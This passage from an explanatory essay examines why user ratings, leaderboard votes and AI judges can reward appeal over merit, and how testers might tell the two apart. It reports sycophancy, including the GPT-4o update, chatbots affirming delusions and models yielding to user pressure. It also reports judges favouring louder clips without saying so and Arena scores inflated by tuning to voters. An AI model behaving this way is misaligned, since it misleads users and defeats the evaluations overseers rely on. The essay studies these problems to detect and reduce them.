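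Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often than average when there were signs that they had acted on what Claude told them. For example, someone might approve of a message that Claude had drafted to their partner, send it, and regret it the next day. People who had come to believe something false were an exception and kept rating their conversations favourably. They had no unwelcome result to correct them, or hadn't noticed it.

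Rewarding a model based on the first rating would train it to write more such messages. A rating collected a week later would be better evidence of whether the message was a good idea, but it still wouldn't reveal a false belief the user still held.

These comparisons don't prove that Claude's influence caused either rating. People who depend heavily on Claude may approve of most of what it writes. Those who regret acting on its advice may also be more likely to come back and say so than those who are content, which would bias the later ratings downward. *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* also notes that these users had usually sought Claude's guidance actively and repeatedly, so they were not simply passive recipients of its influence.

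Average approval can also hide severe cases because they are rare. If one conversation in 1,300 distorts a user's beliefs, and all of those users give a thumbs-down, the overall approval rate falls by less than 0.08 percentage points. A small trial would not detect that drop, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 such cases each day.

The stakes can be high in the conversations where such cases are most common. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the past month. About 44% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those, or roughly 80 people, said they had followed its advice in a major decision such as leaving a job or a partner. Some users therefore act on a chatbot's advice before they can know how it will turn out, though the survey doesn't show whether the advice was bad.

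### Votes on a public leaderboard

Ratings inside a product mostly affect that product. Votes on Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, also affect how outsiders compare companies. Visitors there compare answers from two unnamed models, and Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to their votes, using a scale on which

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_a − R_b)/400))

A 100-point lead means that voters should choose the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Voters don't see the models' names or how others voted, so reputation and herding can't affect their choices. But the score still predicts only what voters will choose. Someone who asks about a point of tax law may be unable to tell which answer is correct, and may well vote for the clearer or longer one.

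Arena's style control is a correction for part of this. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula, so that

log-odds that a wins = (r_a − r_b) + Σ β × (difference in a style feature)

The features are the answer's length and its formatting, such as headings, bold text and lists. The calculation uses all the votes to estimate how much each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, then rates the models with those effects removed. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually much longer. A's log-odds of winning are 0.41. If the estimated effect of the extra length is 0.30, only about 0.11 is left. The lead shrinks to 18 points, and the formula predicts that A would win about 53% of votes if both models' answers were the same length.

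Style control can correct too much or too little. Some long answers are better because they contain a step that the short ones omit, and style control may remove part of that advantage along with the padding. It doesn't correct for confident errors or for flattery, since even a short answer without formatting can flatter users by agreeing with them.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a very high Arena score for one of the models, but the score belonged to an experimental version that it had adapted for conversation. The version developers could download ranked far lower when Arena tested it. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and they changed their rules. The votes for the experimental version were real, so the ranking correctly recorded which answers visitors liked, but it did not measure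 how capable the downloadable model was.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, criticized Arena more broadly. It found that some large companies had tested many private versions of a model on Arena before choosing one to release, and had also received a disproportionate share of the voting data. Arena's operators replied that other developers could test models privately too, and that Arena publishes a score only for the version a company releases.

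How well this reply works depends on why the chosen version scored best. Suppose a company tests 20 versions that voters like equally, and chance moves each score by about 10 points. The top-scoring one will appear about 19 points better than it is. Fresh votes after the release would remove that luck. If the versions do differ in how much they please voters, fresh votes will confirm the winner's advantage, because the company has selected the most pleasing of 20. That advantage could come from more accurate answers or from a more flattering tone, and a buyer can't tell which from the score.

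### Where approval is good evidence

Users often know whether a chatbot has helped them. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether it works, so a thumbs-up given afterwards is based on a test. OpenAI still regards users' ratings as a useful signal and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The evidence against relying on approval comes mainly from conflicts, politics and personal decisions, where people have a stake in being right and may not learn the result for a long time.

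Comfort can also be the help someone wants. The Tyee's *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me* (2026) describes Denise telling her chatbot boyfriend, Nate, about a co-worker who never listened to anyone's ideas. Nate replied with sympathy and a question about why she thought so, whereas a human partner might have started solving the problem. Validation is among the kinds of support people most want from those close to them, and it can reduce the emotional and physical effects of stress. Denise's feeling better is the right outcome to measure if that is what she wanted after a bad day, but a poor one if she is deciding whether to report the co-worker to a manager who has heard only her side.

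People also seem to find chatbots good at this kind of support. *Do people want empathy from AI?* describes earlier research in which people rated AI expressions of support as better and more empathetic than human ones, and felt more heard, although learning that an AI had written them lowered the ratings. *The AI empathy paradox* summarises four studies led by Joshua Wenger in which participants chose to receive empathy from a person over ChatGPT 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher after reading them. Developers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether people want empathy from a chatbot depending on whether they went by people's choices or their ratings.

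*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly mistaken. Cheng and colleagues found that style made no difference, but their participants read one reply about a personal dispute, on which they could form their own opinion, while Liao and Sundar tested trust in false information. The results may differ because people rely more on a chatbot's manner when they can't judge its content. Liao and Sundar also found that tools for checking a claim made users more sceptical, so a developer could add such tools and keep the friendly tone.

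### What developers say about engagement

The leading developers of general-purpose assistants now say they reject engagement as a goal. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that it wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. OpenAI said in the same month, while announcing plans for advertisements, that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Meta has taken a different view of its AI characters, for which Nie and colleagues named engagement as the aim. That aim may be reasonable for entertainment, provided nobody presents the resulting scores as a measure of good advice.

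A promise about the time users spend covers only one kind of user reaction. OpenAI could have kept such a promise in April 2025 and still trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up ratings. A written standard also doesn't control what a model learns. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI's later changes to its procedure are more informative because they allow other evidence to override user approval. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users try new models early and comment on them. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the live trial results are good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the GPT-4o update.

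Making a chatbot less agreeable may be easier than keeping it that way. Lee describes a test by Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. An instruction not to reinforce a user's beliefs in order to please them cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and adding a step in which the model checked its own answer raised the reduction to 77%. Real patients might respond differently from the simulated users. Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to the chatbot that challenged them, so a company that judged such an instruction by return visits might well remove it.

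## Tests that show which target an evaluator follows

Agreement with human preferences, the usual check on an AI evaluator, can mislead in the same way as return visits. If people prefer an answer for a bad reason, an evaluator that has learned to favor answers for that reason will agree with them more often than one that hasn't.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, took 80 sentences spoken by text-to-speech systems and made each clip 6 decibels louder, changing nothing else. Five AI judges compared the louder clips with the originals for naturalness or overall quality. With a tie counted as half a win, the judges favoured the louder clip 57.8% of the time on average, and each judge favoured it more than half the time. Human listeners favoured it 61.2% of the time.

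The listeners gave only 88 judgements on 12 pairs, so their true rate of preference for the louder clip could be anywhere from about 55% to 67%. Turning up the volume doesn't make speech more natural, but a judge that takes volume into account can predict the listeners' choices better. If ties are left out, a judge that always picked the louder clip would agree with the listeners more than half the time, while one that ignored loudness could only guess.

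The judges' explanations did not reveal their preference for louder clips. UniSRM never used the words "loud" or "volume" when explaining these verdicts, though it always used general terms such as "naturalness" or "prosody". Scoring one clip at a time also mostly hid this preference. SQ-LLM gave both versions identical scores when it rated them separately, but favoured the louder one 59.1% of the time when it compared them directly.

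### Pairs that divide voters from experts

If voters and experts agree about most items, an evaluator can usually match the experts by following the votes. Suppose voters and experts choose the same post in 80 of 100 pairs. Evaluator A always picks the voters' choice, so it matches the experts in 80 pairs. Evaluator B also picks the experts' choice 80% of the time, but its rate is the same whether or not the voters agree with the experts.

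| Pairs | A agrees with experts | B agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on which voters and experts agree | 80 | 64 |
| 20 on which they disagree | 0 | 16 |
| All 100 | 80 | 80 |

The evaluators have equal overall scores, and only their choices on the 20 disputed pairs distinguish them. The famous author's charity post and the unknown author's correction would make a good disputed pair.

Selecting pairs for disagreement also selects for mistakes, because a pair is more likely to end up among the 20 if an expert misread one of the posts. A second group of experts should therefore grade the disputed pairs from scratch before anyone tests an evaluator on them.

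Questions with known answers don't need a panel. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, wrote several versions of the same quiz questions, keeping the right answer and changing the three wrong ones. They measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. These are the results for two models from 2025 on 874 questions:

| Wrong options | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
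|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 65.1% correct | 62.8% correct |
| All more popular than the right answer | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 67.3% | 64.6% |

The models were about nine percentage points less accurate when popularity favoured the wrong answers than when it favoured the right one. Abdallah and colleagues also emphasise a negative correlation between being correct and choosing a popular option, but this is less reliable than the change in accuracy because their design partly builds it in. When every wrong option is more popular than the right one, any correct choice is an unpopular choice. For a small model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the correlation went from −0.23 to −0.89 while accuracy went only from 31.2% to 31.1%.

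Page views measure attention rather than approval, so the experiment shows that these models favor familiar names. That is only one way an evaluator of essays could start predicting votes.

### Edits to appeal and edits to substance

A tester can also compare an evaluator's scores for two versions of one item. Giving the charity post a catchier title changes its appeal but not its argument. Adding a double count to a correct calculation, with the length and tone unchanged, does the opposite. An evaluator that judges merit should keep its score the same for the catchier title and lower it for the double count. One that predicts votes well should raise its score for the catchier title, and should barely react to the double count if most readers would miss it.

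Both edits are necessary, because an evaluator that gave every post a seven would pass the first test. An evaluator that fails the second test may be following votes, or it may be unable to find the double count. Asking it directly to check the calculation would help show which.

Reacting to an appeal edit doesn't prove that an evaluator is predicting an audience's reaction either. Huo and colleagues recorded 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one worded more fully than the other. The judges favoured the fuller wording 70.7% of the time, but listeners favoured it only 54.7% of the time, which could be chance. Length alone didn't explain the judges' preference, since adding silence or repeating the short sentence made a clip less likely to win. The judges were rewarding something that listeners hardly cared about and that didn't add merit. Without data from listeners, a tester might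 have concluded that the judges had learned what listeners like.

When nobody has edited the items, statistics can provide a weaker version of the test. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, holding length and some other features constant. When an answer's lead in citations was one standard deviation larger, researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose it, and the judge Skywork was 12.8 points less likely to do so. Two other judges showed no clear effect. But answers with many citations may also differ in ways nobody measured. Adding citations to an existing answer, or removing them, would avoid that problem.

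### Hiding the author, the date and the votes

A tester can remove the author's name, the date and the vote count and have the evaluator score the same texts again, but swapping these details is more informative. If the tester attaches a famous name to a random half of the texts and those texts score 0.8 points higher on average than the rest, the name raises the evaluator's scores by about 0.8 points.

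If nothing changes, the evaluator may still be following votes. It may recognise the author from the text, as Botas acknowledged about his graders, or it may have read the post and its votes during training. Using unpublished texts would rule out prior exposure in training and make recognising the author less likely, but the evaluator could still predict votes from the jokes, the confident tone or the choice of target.

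Some details also matter to merit. A review of the evidence on a drug may have been excellent in 2019 but be dangerously out of date now, so hiding its date would make the evaluator worse at judging whether to rely on it. Hiding vote counts is less of a problem, because they don't help a reader check a calculation.

### Asking the same evaluator both questions

A tester can change only the instruction, from predicting a post's votes to assessing its merit, and compare the scores. Any difference must come from that change or from chance, so the tester runs each prompt twice to measure the part due to chance. If two runs of each prompt correlate at 0.90 and the merit scores correlate with the forecasts at 0.88, changing the instruction has had almost no effect. A correlation of only 0.60 would mean the model is doing something different when asked about merit.

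If the merit scores and the forecasts are nearly identical, one target may have replaced the other, but the similarity doesn't show which. The merit scores may have drifted towards popularity, or the forecasts may have drifted towards merit, as happened when models told to write viral answers produced careful reasoning. Clearly different scores don't prove that the merit scores are good. Disputed pairs can help with both problems, because on those pairs the merit scores should agree more with the experts and the forecasts more with the voters.

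### Waiting for the outcome

Later events sometimes show whether work was sound, as when a laboratory repeats an experiment or a charity recalculates its figures and publishes a correction. If an evaluator gave higher scores to the work that held up, its users have evidence, independent of anyone's taste, that it follows merit. The test requires outcomes that concern merit, and later sales, prizes and citations are mostly further audience reactions.

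The evaluator's training data may also contain the outcome. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had to consider this problem, called contamination, when asking 15 language models for probabilities on 254 questions from prediction markets. It could also affect an evaluator of old Forum posts if the training data included the comment that exposed the double count. Testers can avoid contamination by using only outcomes that became known after the training data ended, but they have to wait for those outcomes.

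These tests also need many outcomes. A well-argued post may give a project a 70% chance of success, and the project may still fail. One failure is weak evidence against the post or the evaluator that praised it.

### Separating votes from expert ratings

Testers who have votes and expert ratings for the same posts can use partial correlation, which estimates how closely two measures are related when a third is held fixed. Comparing an evaluator with votes alone, as in the Forum's check against karma, supplies only one of the three correlations required. If E is the evaluator's score, X the experts' rating and V the votes, the formula is

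r(E,X with V fixed) = [r(E,X) − r(E,V) × r(X,V)] / √[(1 − r(E,V)²) × (1 − r(X,V)²)]

Suppose the evaluator correlates with votes at 0.5, the experts also correlate with votes at 0.5, and the evaluator correlates with the experts at 0.3. The 0.3 might look like modest evidence that the evaluator detects merit. With votes held fixed, however, its link to the experts almost disappears:

(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.07

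With the experts' ratings held fixed, its link to votes mostly survives:

(0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5) / √(0.91 × 0.75) = 0.35 / 0.826 = 0.42

The evaluator's score predicts votes fairly well among posts that the experts rate equally, but it barely predicts the experts' preferences among posts with equal votes. We would expect this from an evaluator that follows audience reaction and matches the experts only because voters partly agree with them.

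Noise in the expert ratings could produce the same figures. Experts get tired, misread posts and use the scale differently, so posts with the same rating can still differ in merit. If votes partly reflect merit, an evaluator that responds only to merit will still correlate with votes when expert ratings are held fixed.

The size of this error depends on how much of the variation in the ratings reflects merit. If the noise is unrelated to votes and to the evaluator, the true correlations with merit are the observed ones divided by the square root of that share. The same three observed correlations then imply:

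| Share of variation in expert ratings that reflects merit | Evaluator's link to merit, votes fixed | Evaluator's link to votes, merit fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.00 |

In the last row, the evaluator is connected to votes only through merit, although the raw figures seemed to show the opposite. That row also implies that votes correlate with merit at 0.91. If nobody believes that Forum votes track merit that closely, the evaluator probably does follow votes to some extent.

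Testers can estimate the noise in expert grades by having two experts grade every post independently. If the experts use the same standard and make unrelated errors, the correlation between their grades estimates the share of the variation in grades that reflects merit. Averaging grades from more experts raises this share. For example, if it is 30% for one expert, it is about 63% for the average of four. Experts who all make the same mistake will look more reliable than they are.

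*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Experts would grade the coach's answers without seeing the AI judges' scores, and a judge would pass if it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. So far the researchers have compared the AI judges only with each other, and they warn that judges can agree and still be wrong if they share a bias.

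Small samples can also make the result inconclusive. With 50 posts, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.07 runs from about −0.22 to 0.34, so the evaluator could be of some use or none.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

Even when there are no experts to ask, a crowd may contain a few people who know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find that answer by asking everyone what they think it is and how they expect other people to answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more support than people predicted.

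Researchers asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how many others would say yes. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority knew that the capital is Harrisburg and expected to be outvoted. The people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree. Support for "yes" fell short of the average forecast, so the method correctly chose "no".

A numerical example shows why this works. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes when it isn't. People who know these percentages but aren't sure which case is true will predict a yes vote somewhere in between, perhaps 75%. The actual yes vote is 60%, so "no" gets 40% of the vote, more than the 25% people predicted. A majority vote would give the wrong answer in this case, and weighting votes by confidence didn't help with the Philadelphia question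 because both sides were about equally sure.

The same could happen with the charity post. If 80 of 100 readers miss the double counting and call the calculation correct, but readers predicted on average that 90 would, the surprisingly popular answer is that the calculation is wrong. This works only if some readers find the mistake and realise that others will miss it.

Across 490 questions with two possible answers, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It removed 48% of the errors on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. It also did better than a majority vote of dermatologists at telling harmless skin lesions from malignant ones. In an art test, people guessed the prices of 90 works. An average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals recognised it only 10% of the time.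 The method corrected for this by choosing a high price when only about a quarter of the votes supported it.

The art test shows that the method can improve forecasts of the market, a kind of audience reaction, but not that it can identify good paintings. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for panels on artistic or scientific merit, where nobody can look up the right answer. They accept that the method can't go beyond the evidence people have, and that someone could manipulate it by giving a falsely low forecast for the answer they want to win.

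### Trying the method on language models

Trials with language models have had mixed results. An early one, *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023), adapted the idea to text generated by GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. Choosing surprisingly likely answers raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, by up to 24 percentage points, but it didn't help in every case.

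*Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) tried majority voting, confidence weighting and the surprisingly popular method on several open models, and found that the wisdom of crowds didn't carry over to them. According to gentic.news' *The Limits of Crowd Wisdom*, the models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true. The surprisingly popular method also needs an informed minority, which a crowd of models may lack because many models learned the same misconceptions from similar data.

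In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 16 groups of four models. It did worse than majority voting in all 16 on MMLU, a set of exam questions with known answers. It did better in 15 of the 16 on UltraFeedback, where the models had to predict which of two responses was preferred. This is the opposite of what one would want from a method for separating truth from popularity. But the exam questions also had four options instead of two, and Ai and colleagues didn't ask the models for forecasts, instead estimating them from how the models' answers had matched on other questions.

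*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) trains a model with a related scoring rule, the Bayesian Truth Serum. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times while a user presses it to take one side. Each response includes an answer and a forecast of how the other responses will divide. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and the forecast earns a separate score for accuracy. If 40% of the responses say "false" when the forecasts averaged 20%, each "false" answer earns log(0.4/0.2), or 0.69, and each "true" answer earns log(0.6/0.8), or −0.29.

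After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers. It rewarded the model for reporting what it believed, so a false belief that didn't come from the user could easily remain. The forecasts may not be essential, since a different rule that gives larger rewards for rare answers and uses no forecasts had much the same effect.

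### Testing a reward model by what it trains

A reward model can do well on fixed pairs of answers and still train a bad chatbot, so Frick, Li and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and checked it against the results of actual training (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024). The benchmark tests preference and correctness separately. The preference part contains 16,038 pairs of answers with votes from Chatbot Arena. The correctness part has 2,555 questions whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each from the same model. Correct and incorrect responses in this part tend to have a similar style, so an evaluator can't rely on style alone.

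They also tested LLM judges, using prompts from two existing benchmarks. The results for two of the judges show how little agreement with voters can reveal:

| Judge | Prompt | Agrees with voters | Picks the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard | 67.3% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Arena-Hard | 64.3% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 59% |

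Switching prompts changed Claude's agreement with voters by two points and its correctness by nine. Llama was worse at finding correct answers with the prompt that made it agree more with voters, so a developer who chose by agreement would have picked the wrong prompt for any task where accuracy matters.

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of a small Llama model, to see which measure predicts the results of training. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained copies and a few untrained models. Accuracy on the preference pairs predicted these votes better than accuracy on the correctness questions did. The researchers report a correlation of up to 0.77 between their evaluation and the voters' ranking, though with nine models the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 0.95.

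Visitors to the same site supplied both the preference labels and the final votes, so the study tested whether one set of votes predicts another. The result therefore doesn't show that preference is the better test of a reward model in general. When the researchers applied style control to the final votes, the preference measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before.

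Of two reward models from the InternLM2 family, the larger picked correct answers slightly more often (63% against 60%). But the chatbot trained with it scored 1173 on Arena, below the 1204 of the chatbot trained with the smaller one and about level with the untrained model's 1178. We can't tell from the votes whether it was a worse chatbot or a more accurate one that visitors enjoyed less.

Later experiments haven't fully closed this gap. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the judge that scored the finished stories was also trained on Reddit votes. Mytsyk and colleagues checked their trained model against correct answers, but only on true-or-false questions. Testing Frick and colleagues' nine chatbots on questions with checkable answers, and comparing the results with the votes, would show whether the reward models that produce the chatbots voters prefer also produce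 the most accurate ones.
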